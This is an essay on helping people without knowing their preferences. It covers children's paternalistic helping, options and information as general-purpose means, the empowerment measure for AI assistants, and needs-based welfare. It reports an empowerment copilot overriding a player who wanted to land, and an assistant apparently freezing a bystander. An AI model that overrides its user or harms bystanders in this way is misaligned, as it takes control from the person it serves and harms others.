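People often say what they want, so the helper doesn't have to infer it. But they usually ask for a means to their goal, and they may have picked the wrong one. If a woman who wants a drink of water asks for the red cup without knowing that it has a hole in it, the helper has to choose between giving her that cup and helping her drink.

In *When kids know better* (2013), Alia Martin and Kristina Olson tested how three-year-olds respond when someone asks for an object that won't serve her goal. According to Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, 58 children first examined working and useless versions of objects, such as a good marker and a dried-up one. When an experimenter then asked for the useless one, the children usually gave her the working one instead. Both Nicholson and BPS Research Digest (2013) report that the children readily handed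 over the faulty object when it would serve her purpose, so they weren't merely avoiding broken things.

De Font-Reaulx's account of values helps to explain what the children were doing. On this account, an outcome's value to someone is whatever it is worth to her in itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose that drinking is worth 10 to the woman and not drinking is worth 0, and that she cares nothing for the red cup in itself. Then the cup's value to her is

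10 × [P(drinks | gets the red cup) − P(drinks | doesn't get it)]

If the woman assumes that nobody will offer her another cup, she puts these probabilities at 1 and 0, so the red cup is worth 10. The child has seen the hole and knows that the first probability is also 0, so the cup is worth nothing. They disagree about the value of the cup but agree about the value of drinking, so the child can refuse the request and still act entirely on what the woman wants.

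To do that, the child has to know *why* she wants the cup. De Font-Reaulx objects that utility functions leave out this kind of information. In his example, a utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* it protects her from the flu. This objection seems a little too strong, since if we assign utilities only to final outcomes, such as being well or ill, and know Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine, we can work out why she wants it. But a ranking of cups alone wouldn't help the child, because it would put the broken one first.

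Psychologists call what the children did "paternalistic helping", which is a bit strong for this case. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's judgement for her own good. Here the child corrects the woman's mistake about the cup, and she still decides whether to drink. She will probably be grateful for the intact cup as soon as she sees the hole in the other one.

Older children expect other people to help in this way too. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping* (2025), Yang and Liberman told children aged 3 to 12 about a character called Alex, who asks Taylor for a cup that Taylor knows is broken. When Alex wanted to drink from it, 48 of 71 children predicted that Taylor would hand over the other cup. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 predicted this, a result consistent with guessing. The older the children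 were, the more often they expected Taylor to depart from the request.

A second study, with 357 children, varied how the two characters felt about each other. When they were classmates, 77 of 129 children expected Taylor to give Alex the sound cup. When they disliked each other, 75 of 120 expected Taylor to hand over the broken one, as requested. Whatever the relationship, the children rated handing over the broken cup as fairly unhelpful. So they apparently understood that someone can do exactly what another person asks without helping. Yang and Liberman suggest that this could be a way of refusing help without appearing to refuse.

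The cup is an easy case because the woman loses nothing by getting a different one. Martin, Lin and Olson, in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, gave 100 five-year-olds a harder choice. A child in another room asked for chocolate, which would make him sick. The five-year-olds overrode the request when they could give him fruit snacks instead, but not when the alternative was carrots. If they had cared only about his health, they would have sent the carrots. Perhaps they thought he wanted a treat, and that fruit snacks would count as one but carrots would not. They may also have thought carrots were too disappointing to give anyone. Either way, they seem to have considered what he would like as well as what he had asked for.

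Alia Martin's example of paternalistic motivation, in Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers*, is a friend who is trying to quit smoking and asks for a cigarette. This case is more difficult than the broken cup because the cigarette will do exactly what she wants it for. She has two goals, and the cigarette serves one but hinders the other. A helper who goes by the goal at hand should give it to her. If he refuses because he thinks quitting matters more to her, he may well be right, but he is comparing her goals, which the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

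De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that it has negligible effects on his health. Like the woman with the cup, he would change his mind if he knew the facts. But she can check the cup by pouring some water into it, whereas he may go on disputing the harm for years. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an artificial helper should go by what such a person wants or by what he would want if he knew better. Knowing that his current goal is to smoke doesn't answer the question.

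### Behaviour that fits several explanations

People make mistakes in what they do as well as in what they ask for. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. Both explanations make his action equally probable, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it doesn't change their relative probability. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he has probably picked up the wrong can, but the observer can't learn that Ben hates anchovies by watching him take it.

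Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a general version of this objection in 2018. Someone's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she pursues it, but an observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of preferences and mistakes fit equally well. The woman with the books may want the cupboard open and be doing her best without a free hand, or she may want it to stay shut and always do the opposite of what would serve her purposes. If her errors are systematic enough, the second explanation predicts everything the first does, so the man could watch her for years and not be able to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to find the right one.

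Sensible people would reject the second explanation because they already assume, for example, that people don't consistently work against themselves. The objection therefore shows that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. The man at the cupboard may still be able to find out, because he has more to go on than her behaviour. The toddlers presumably relied on a similar assumption.

Ordinary mistakes like Ben's are a greater practical problem because they happen too often for a helper to dismiss. But the helper doesn't always have to decide which explanation is correct, because sometimes the same act makes sense under every plausible one. A friend who sees Ben with the can might say, "Those are anchovies." If Ben wanted tuna, this corrects his mistake, and if he wanted anchovies, it takes only a second of his time. In one of Martin and Olson's studies, three-year-olds did something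 similar when they warned an experimenter who was about to use an object that wouldn't serve her goal.

Most everyday help probably works this way. Two descriptions of a woman's preferences might differ on her career, her religion and whether she likes her brother, but both imply that somebody should open the cupboard. The man helping her needs to know only what the two descriptions have in common.

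The reply fails when the right act depends on which explanation is true. If the friend has to put a can in Ben's basket while Ben is elsewhere in the shop, anchovies will be right on one explanation and wrong on the other. The friend then needs to know how likely each explanation is and how much Ben would mind each possible mistake.

Nor can he ignore an explanation just because it is unlikely. The driver who shoved the jogger's car over the cliff may have had good reason to think that the jogger was pushing it. Suppose he was 95 per cent sure. If saving the jogger some effort is worth 1 and losing the car costs him 1,000, the expected value of pushing is

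0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05

With these numbers, he should push only if the chance that the jogger is stretching is less than about one in a thousand. He can't get that threshold from the goal he has inferred, because it depends on how much the jogger cares about keeping the car compared with moving it a few metres. This is cardinal information, even if anyone could roughly guess it.

In other cases, such as the colleague's birthday present, there is no behaviour to interpret. The man with thirty euros could follow the advice from 2009 and wait for her to pick a specific goal, but she may not pick one before her birthday, and it may not be one he can help with for that money.

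## Help that serves almost any aim

If the man in the office learns nothing more about his colleague before her birthday, he could still give her a voucher that dozens of shops accept, or tell her that her train home is late, without knowing what she likes or is trying to do. Money, health, information and additional options are *general-purpose means*, things useful for very many aims. Perhaps a helper who provides only these does not need to know the recipient's preferences at all.

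### An extra option

In a 2009 reply to Yudkowsky, one user described someone who has to choose between A and B, and a helper who can offer her C as well. If her preferences among the three are complete and transitive, the user argued, offering C helps her, or at least doesn't hurt her. The helper needn't know anything else about her beliefs or values.

Provided the offer doesn't change how she ranks A and B, the proof takes two lines:

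1. Since her preferences are complete and transitive, at least one of the three options is as good, by her own ranking, as each of the others, and she chooses such an option.
2. Whatever she would have chosen from A and B is still available, so what she chooses now is at least as good.

The argument needs both axioms. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like the stamp collector, none of the three is best, so the first line fails. If she can't compare C with A, she may end up with C, and the helper can say only that she hasn't taken something she likes less.

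The conclusion is also rather weak, because it rules out harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. If the colleague doesn't drink, adding a third wine to a list of two does nothing for her. C helps only if she likes it better than both A and B. A helper who knows nothing about her, and thinks every ranking of the three is equally likely, should give C a one in three chance of helping. If she already has ten options, an eleventh has a one in eleven chance. He can improve his chances by learning something about her, or by offering her money, which amounts to offering everything she could buy with it (though people don't always treat cash and goods alike).

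The proof also relies on some assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- She knows what the options are and what each would bring her.
- She chooses according to her preferences.
- Considering C and turning it down costs her nothing.
- Nobody else behaves differently because she has C.

The first fails if C is a glass of bleach that she mistakes for water. A helper also can't always count on her ranking of A and B staying the same. The economist Amartya Sen imagined someone who would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but who goes home when the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something from the offer about what tea with this person might involve, so her choice isn't inconsistent.

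### Free information

A similar result holds for information. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how well people could decide using them. His work implies that someone who maximises expected utility and decides alone never expects to lose by receiving free information.

Suppose the colleague is choosing between an open-air concert and the cinema. The concert is worth 1 to her if the evening is dry and 0 if it rains, the film is worth 0.6 either way, and she puts the chance of rain at one half. The concert then has an expected utility of 0.5, so she picks the film. Now the man in the office offers to look up a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be. If the forecast is dry, the concert is worth 0.8 and she goes. If the forecast is rain, the concert is worth only 0.2 and she sees the film. The two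 forecasts are equally likely, so before hearing which it is she can expect

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

This is 0.1 more than she could expect without the forecast. If the forecast were right only 55 per cent of the time, she would see the film whatever it predicted, and her expected utility would stay at 0.6. It can't fall lower, because she can always ignore the forecast.

The man doesn't have to know any of these numbers. He can even tell which of the two forecasts is better for her, since anyone could turn the 80 per cent forecast into the 55 per cent one by reversing some of its predictions at random. Blackwell showed that when one source is a scrambled version of another in this way, no expected-utility maximiser does better with the scrambled one. But neither a weather forecast nor a film review is a scrambled version of the other, so if he has time to pass on only one, he needs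 to know something about her decision.

The result concerns what she can expect beforehand, and she will still sometimes trust a dry forecast and get caught in the rain. It also assumes that she values information only because it helps her choose. If she is halfway through a detective novel, she won't want him to tell her who did it. And it covers only one person at a time. If everybody could learn for free who would fall ill next year, those who would stay healthy would have no reason to buy insurance, and the others couldn't afford it. People who would all have liked to insure themselves this year might then be unable to.

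### Options that do harm

A woman who is trying to give up smoking may prefer a room without cigarettes to the same room with a packet on the table, even if she is sure that she won't touch it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a theory of such preferences in 2001. They gave each option *x* two numbers: *u*(*x*), its value to her leaving temptation aside, and *v*(*x*), how tempting it is. The value to her of a menu *M* is then

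U(M) = max<sub>x∈M</sub> [u(x) + v(x)] − max<sub>y∈M</sub> v(y)

She picks the option whose two numbers have the highest sum. Resisting the most tempting option places a burden on her equal to the difference in temptation between that option and the one she picks.

Suppose tea has a value of 5 and doesn't tempt her at all, while a cigarette has a value of 1 and a temptation of 3. A menu with only tea is worth 5. If a friend adds a cigarette, she still picks tea, because 5 is more than 1 + 3, but the menu is now worth only 5 − 3 = 2. If the temptation were 6, she would smoke, and the menu would be worth (1 + 6) − 6 = 1. The friend makes her worse off in both cases, and she could have told him so in advance, since she ranks the menus consistently. The 2009 proof doesn't account for this loss because it is based only on what she ends up with, which in the first case is the same cup of tea.

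An option can also hurt the person who has it by changing how other people act. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, pointed out that a bargainer often gains by being unable to do something. Suppose a woman wants to buy a flat that the owner would sell for 190,000 euros, and he knows she can't raise more than 200,000. Then her uncle announces that he will lend her another 20,000 if she needs it. She can refuse the loan, but the owner now knows she could take it, and he may hold out for 215,000. Schelling also discussed the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, and nobody can usefully threaten her over it. If officials offered receipts showing how she voted, she would gain an option but lose that protection.

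The philosopher David Velleman has described a related problem, in which people expect someone to explain why she hasn't used an option. *Authenticity and Enhancement*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, recounts his example of duelling. Where duels are legal, a man who is challenged may do better to accept than to lose face, but he would do better still if nobody challenged him. A ban can therefore benefit him even if he would always have chosen wisely.

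In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman uses this point to argue against giving patients the option of euthanasia. He imagines a patient who still finds his life worth living as long as he can spend it with his family and friends in a dignified way. Without the option, he would simply go on living, but once he has it, his family and friends may start to wonder why he doesn't take it. If they come to think him unreasonable, he loses what made his life worthwhile. He may then be right that he is better off taking the option, although he would have been best off without it, so the argument doesn't depend on patients choosing to die by mistake. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), which examines the argument, describes the burden as having to justify one's continued existence to seem reasonable.

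This harm depends on what the people around the patient think. If they assumed that a dependent life can be worth living, the patient would have little to justify. Some people also find the same option a comfort. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a reply to Velleman, discusses Brittany Maynard, who had untreatable brain cancer and decided to end her life in Oregon, where the law allows doctors to assist. She wrote that having the choice gave her "a sense of peace". Velleman thinks control over one's death is itself a burden. Both may be right about different patients, in which case nobody can say whether the option helps without knowing something about the patient and their family.

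Having many options might also be a burden because choosing takes effort. In a well-known experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 jams for tasting in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 30 per cent bought jam when there were 6 kinds and 3 per cent when there were 24. But later experiments often didn't show this effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined results from 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was close to zero, though it varied considerably between studies.

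Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in a second meta-analysis in 2015, using 99 results. They found that large selections tended to cause trouble when the options were complicated, the task was difficult, people wanted to spend little effort, or they were unsure what they preferred. So a helper who adds a third option to two probably doesn't need to worry much about choice overload. But the last condition poses a problem for the argument from 2009. Offering more options looked most useful when the recipient's preferences were unknown, and if she is unsure of them herself, a long list may be hard for her to use.

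### Goods for nearly any plan of life

John Rawls wanted to compare how well off people are without deciding whose aims are best. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed comparing their shares of *primary goods*, which he thought useful for nearly any rational plan of life. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He classed health and intelligence as natural primary goods because society has less direct control over them.

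Rawls was writing about just institutions, but one person helping another can use the same idea. A farmer, a violinist and a nun have very different plans, but a stranger could help all three by protecting their health or their freedom to live as they choose.

Money is less clearly useful to the nun. Rawls accepted that some people might not want more of the primary goods, for religious reasons for example, but he replied that nobody would force them to take more. This is the argument about the extra option again, with the same exceptions. A nun who inherits a fortune can give it away, but her relatives may press her for it first. Adina Schwartz objected in 1973 that a person whose ideal is a modest life of satisfying work could be worse off with more than a certain amount of wealth. If so, even a list this general favours some plans over others.

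In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen made a different objection. Suppose two people have the same income and the same rights, but one can't walk. She may have to spend much of her money on getting about, which the other does for nothing. Measured by primary goods they are equally well off, yet she can do much less with her share. Sen thought Rawls had paid too much attention to goods and too little to what goods do for people. He suggested comparing what people are able to do, which he called their capabilities.

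For a helper with a bicycle to give away, whether the recipient can ride it matters more than whether she likes cycling. A bicycle adds an option only for someone who can ride it, and a printed timetable is information only to someone who can read it. The helper can judge whether such general-purpose means would be of use to her without asking what she wants, but he does have to know something about her body, her skills and where she lives.

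### A measure of control

Computer scientists have tried to express how much someone is able to do as a number. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called *empowerment*, which is high when a person's present actions make a large difference to what happens later. It uses the mutual information between her action *A* and a later state of the world *S*:

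I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before he learns what she does, and H(S | A) is his uncertainty afterwards.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and picks a door at random. To an observer, the four rooms are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Once he sees which door she picks, he knows which room she will enter, so the mutual information between her choice and where she ends up is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, the mutual information is 0 because she stays in the hall whichever door she tries. It is also 0 if every door opens onto a corridor that takes her to one of the four rooms at random, because her choice doesn't affect which room she reaches.

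Klyubin and his colleagues defined empowerment as the highest mutual information possible between a person's actions and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing those actions. Engineers call this the channel capacity. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so actions that lead to the same state count as one option. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates several doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening every door gives her no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones.

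### Assistants that don't know the goal

Du and colleagues tested whether an artificial assistant could help someone by increasing her empowerment, without working out her goal. They placed a simulated person in a grid, trapped behind blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square she was trying to reach. It estimated her empowerment by counting the different positions she and the blocks could end up in.

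For comparison, they also tried assistants that inferred her goal from her movements. Some chose between two possible goals, and others treated every square as a possible goal. Each arrangement had 100 trials, and a trial failed if she hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps. The results below give the share of trials in which she reached her goal and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

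| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Increases her empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Infers her goal from two, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers her goal from two, with the right one missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers her goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Knows her goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

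The assistants that inferred her goal usually failed by putting a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave them no new evidence, and they never corrected the mistake. The empowering assistant avoided this mistake, but with its help she needed two and a half times as many steps from the centre as she did with an assistant that knew her goal. It is probably the better helper when a wrong guess would have serious consequences and the worse one when her goal is fairly obvious.

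Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. One version learned only from whether the landings succeeded. The other also received a bonus for empowerment, estimated roughly from how widely the craft's position could vary after a series of random moves. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 33 per cent with the second. They also agreed more strongly that the second made parts of the task easier.

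When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, even though the player wanted to land. Hovering keeps empowerment high because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, unlike one on the ground.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method for more complicated settings. Instead of the highest influence a person could have, they measured the influence she has given how she actually behaves, and called this *effective empowerment*. Where *a<sub>t</sub>* is her action at time *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state at that time, and *s*<sup>+</sup> is a state some way into the future, it is

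ℰ = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> I(a<sub>t</sub>; s<sup>+</sup> | s<sub>t</sub>) ]

The E on the right stands for the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the near future more weight than the distant future. The method estimates the mutual information by learning to predict later states with and without the person's action as an input. If including her action greatly improves the prediction, she has a lot of influence.

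Oddly, this version assigns no effective empowerment to someone who always takes the left-hand door, even if all four doors are open, because her action is completely predictable. The measure describes the control she exercises and can leave out control she has but doesn't use.

In the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested both methods, again without real people, in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant, 39 with an assistant that inferred the cook's aims, and 5 with the older method. In the same order, the scores were 8.4, 6.0, 6.0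 and 5.7 in a ring-shaped kitchen, and 72, 59, 60 and 37 in a third layout. Because the random assistant often beat the others, the comparison with it is perhaps the most informative, and it shows moderate gains for the new method.

### From empowerment to getting what one wants

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem connecting effective empowerment with how well the person does by her own lights:

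√ℰ ≤ (β / *e*) × J

J is her average reward across the different aims she might have, β measures how reliably she picks the actions that serve her aim, and *e* is about 2.718. Rearranged, the theorem gives a minimum for J of (*e* / β) × √ℰ. An assistant that quadruples her effective empowerment therefore doubles this minimum. Her actual reward may not double, because it may already have been well above the minimum.

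The proof assumes that she is more likely to take an action the better it serves her aim, and that she can reach any state given enough time. The measure must also cover a long enough future, with γ close to 1. Finally, her possible aims must be spread evenly over all the ways of valuing the states of the world, so that she is no more likely to want to be indoors than standing in a puddle. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) restates the same inequality for AI systems that act on their own.

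The last assumption is hardly true of people. Even if it were, the guarantee would concern the average over all aims, and a particular person has only some of them. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. Like the player who wants to land, they want something that requires giving up some of their options.

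The argument from 2009 doesn't have this problem. It implies that adding an option does no harm under certain conditions, and it leaves the recipient free to close off as many options as she likes. An assistant that tries to keep as many options open for her as possible may resist when she closes them. This seems a good reason for a helper to offer empowerment rather than maximise it.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea in a way that largely avoids the difficulty. They trained an assistant to suggest code while a programmer types. Programmers often complain that such assistants start well but then write something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to complete only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. A language model estimated how likely each continuation was, and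 the assistant learned to suggest the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, at a time. They didn't know which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Its suggestions averaged 44 characters, against 82 for the untrained one, so brevity may explain some of the difference. The participants worked on only two programming puzzles, and everyday code can look quite different.

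This assistant has no information about what a particular programmer is trying to build, but it has some information about preferences because it relies on a model of what people usually write next.

### More options for one person, fewer for another

An option that is good for the person who receives it may be bad for somebody nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. Each grid contained a user, an assistant that served only the user, and a bystander with their own goals. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less influence over what happened than they would have with an assistant acting at random.

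An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on its abilities. One that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 per cent. The 96 per cent rate came from grids where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, and the researchers suspect that it did this to stop the bystander getting in the user's way. With the same ability, the assistant that maximised empowerment had the lowest rate, 27 per cent. Help that infers goals can therefore harm bystanders as well as help that ignores them can.

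Sometimes the assistant harmed a bystander by doing nothing. When the bystander started in a corner behind a box, the assistant left the box there because the user did not need that corner. An assistant acting at random would occasionally have moved the box.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did considerably worse. A helper that measures options instead of preferences must still decide whose gain matters more.

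### Which options count

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that mutual information has no clear connection with achieving goals. They follow Sen in starting from what people are able to achieve, and propose a different measure of a person's power:

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

For each possible goal *g*, C<sub>g</sub> is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced if it would take a long time. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours goals she can rely on reaching. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Ignoring delays, someone who can be certain of achieving either of two goals then has log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance of achieving any of four goals has log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

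The measure also allows for people's mistakes. If a person with many options is more likely to pick one she didn't intend, adding more will eventually reduce her power. In a simple model with one goal for each option, the best number of options is about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably she chooses. With ζ at 2, this comes to about 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. An assistant using the measure would also sometimes ask her to confirm an order, in case she had given it by mistake. Heitzig and Potham derive these results mathematically and haven't tested them on people. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they cautiously suggested that such an objective might be safer for AI systems than one based directly on utility.

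But someone has to decide what counts as a possible goal. Suppose a helper can either offer a woman in a wheelchair 16 shades of grey paint or build a ramp that lets her into the library. If each shade counts as a separate goal, the paint gives her log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits of power, while the ramp gives her 1 bit, since she can now be inside or outside. Almost anyone would build the ramp. The helper could make the measure favor the ramp by counting all the paints as one goal, or by counting each thing she might read in the library as a separate goal, but he would make either change only because he already thinks the library matters more.

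Economists had met this problem before. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that a few plausible-looking conditions on freedom of choice imply that menus should be compared by counting their options. Sen replied that, by this measure, a person has as much freedom when her three options are bad, awful and gruesome as when all three are excellent. He concluded that one can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering what she has reason to prefer.

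The difficulty is easy to miss in the experiments with artificial assistants because their designers knew roughly what mattered. Du and colleagues counted the positions that the person and the blocks could occupy, which suited a person trying to get somewhere. If she had built a wall out of those blocks, the same assistant would have taken it apart. Heitzig and Potham say their own approach could go wrong in several places, including the choice of possible goals, since a designer might choose a convenient but inaccurate set.

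A helper who adds an option without taking anything away can leave the recipient to decide whether it matters. But if he has to choose between the paint and the ramp, he needs some idea of what people want. Knowing what most people in her position want is enough, unless she is unusual. De Font-Reaulx relied on the same sort of knowledge in the example of the scorpion in the bedroom.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could begin with no view about a person's goals, then give each goal more or less weight as it learned about her. At first, it would try to increase her ability to achieve almost anything. If it eventually gave all the weight to one goal, it could increase her power only by making that goal easier to reach, and it would be doing the same job as the man at the cupboard.

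## The view that needs, not preferences, guide help

Almost anyone would build the ramp rather than supply the grey paint, and a simple explanation is that people need to get about and don't need sixteen shades of grey. According to this view, a helper has to know what is good for people, which is often what they prefer, and should go by it even when they prefer something else.

According to an influential account by the philosopher David Wiggins, a person needs something, roughly, if she will be seriously harmed without it, however things realistically turn out. She can therefore need vitamin C without having heard of it. Some needs are easy to discover on this account. For example, a doctor can learn from a blood test that a patient needs insulin, without asking about her plans. But the helper must also have some idea of what counts as harm, and the three accounts of welfare sometimes disagree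 about that. They agree that hunger and untreated illness are harms, and the view that needs should guide help is most plausible in these cases.

### Recipients who can't say what they want

When a baby cries, her father checks whether she is hungry, wet or too hot. He may be guessing at her preferences, since she would presumably like the discomfort to stop. But a baby has no preference about measles vaccination, except perhaps to avoid the needle. A preference theorist could say that she would want the vaccine if she were informed and thinking clearly. But a baby who understood measles would be so different from a real one that she might no longer want to be carried or sung to.

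He could appeal instead to what she will want as an adult. That works for the vaccine, but her adult preferences will depend partly on how her parents raise her. The philosopher Tiberius points out in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that people expect good parents to instil the right desires in their children. If welfare is only the satisfaction of desires, it is unclear what makes some desires right.

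Animals have preferences, but these can mislead a helper. An injured hedgehog curls up when someone tries to examine it and will eagerly drink a saucer of milk, although milk gives hedgehogs diarrhoea. Someone who knows about hedgehogs will give it water and take it to a vet, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the species but hardly any about this particular hedgehog.

The baby and the hedgehog are better evidence for this view than a man who throws a rope to a drowning stranger. What the baby and the hedgehog want now is a poor guide to what would help them. The man also knows nothing specific about the stranger, but he can be almost certain that she would prefer to live, so his case doesn't favour needs over preferences.

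### Wanting something for someone's sake

Darwall (2002) holds in *Welfare and Rational Care* that a person's good is what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her. "Should" here means that wanting it would be rational, or make sense, for someone who cared.

What is good for a person can differ from what she values. Darwall describes a depressed man who would rather sleep alone than go out with friends, although he knows he would enjoy going out. He might agree that going out would be better for him but ask why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring about. He is mistaken, but he would be contradicting himself only if "good for me" simply meant "what I value". A helper who adopted his values would leave him in bed, while a friend who cared about him would want him to go out, though dragging him there might still be unwise.

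Darwall explains the difference by contrasting empathy with sympathy. The friend feels empathy when he imagines how worthless the man feels. Anyone who cares about the man feels sympathy, and sees him and his welfare as important. A helper probably needs both, because empathy may help him understand why the man would not welcome an invitation to a party.

People who aren't depressed can also put other things ahead of their own welfare, as the woman who chose the rain forest over her career did. Barrett counts toward her welfare only what she desires for her own sake. Darwall instead asks what anyone who cared about her should want for her, so his proposal also covers a baby who has no desires about her life as a whole.

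The proposal would be circular if caring about someone just meant wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that caring is a psychological state we can recognise without defining it. We say that a man wants his friend to do well because he cares about her, never the reverse. If she suffers, he will be sad for her, whereas someone who merely wanted her to do well would be disappointed.

A helper may still not learn much from this. In another of Darwall's examples, a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends could both care about him, agree on all the other facts, and disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall uses the disagreement to show that calling something good for a person means that one should want it for him. But a friend deciding whether to mention the sales figures already knows that he should want what is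 best for the novelist, and needs to know what that is. Darwall also accepts that helping someone to realise her values is almost always a significant part of promoting her welfare, so the friend should usually find out what the novelist values.

### The man who wants a monument

T. M. Scanlon's argument in *Preference and urgency* (1975) concerns what people can ask of one another. He describes a man who is willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose a stranger could help him with either just as easily. Scanlon thinks the man has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help in getting enough to eat, even though he cares at least as much about the monument. Scanlon allows that a project so important to the man may give him *some* claim on others.

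Scanlon calls a standard for comparing benefits *subjective* if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and *objective* otherwise. By a subjective standard, the monument should count for at least as much as the food. Few people would accept that, so we seem to use an objective standard. Yet Scanlon finds the reasons for using one inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, it would be circular to say that food is urgent because people have strong claims to it, and then say that they have strong claims to it because it is urgent.

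Even if Scanlon is right about the claims, it doesn't follow that food would do the man more good, because the strength of a claim depends on more than how much the help would benefit him. If a neighbour had promised him a cartload of stone, he would have a strong claim to it, but the promise wouldn't make the stone benefit him more. Perhaps his claim on strangers is weak because people should generally pay for their own projects. His brother, who wants to give him something he will treasure, could still sensibly buy him the stone.

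Scanlon later drew a similar distinction himself. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) rejects the common assumption that a single notion of welfare guides a person's own decisions, the efforts of a friend or parent, and moral argument, because the measures used in moral argument depend on ideas about what people owe each other. For example, two people could have equal shares of Rawls's primary goods even if one was much happier and more successful. An official might therefore be right to pay for food and not monuments, while the brother might be right to do the opposite.

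A defender of the needs view must add an account of welfare to show that food would be better for the man. An objective list would probably include health, but it might also include achievement or religious devotion, and could then favour the monument.

Scanlon's 1996 lecture suggests another way to defend the choice of food. He argues that people's reasons for acting usually come from whatever they think makes a thing desirable, and hardly ever from their desires. The man presumably thinks his god deserves a monument. A helper who doesn't believe in this god sees no such reason to build one, but can see why the man should eat. This explains why strangers find it easier to give food, although the man could fairly complain that they were deciding a religious question for him.

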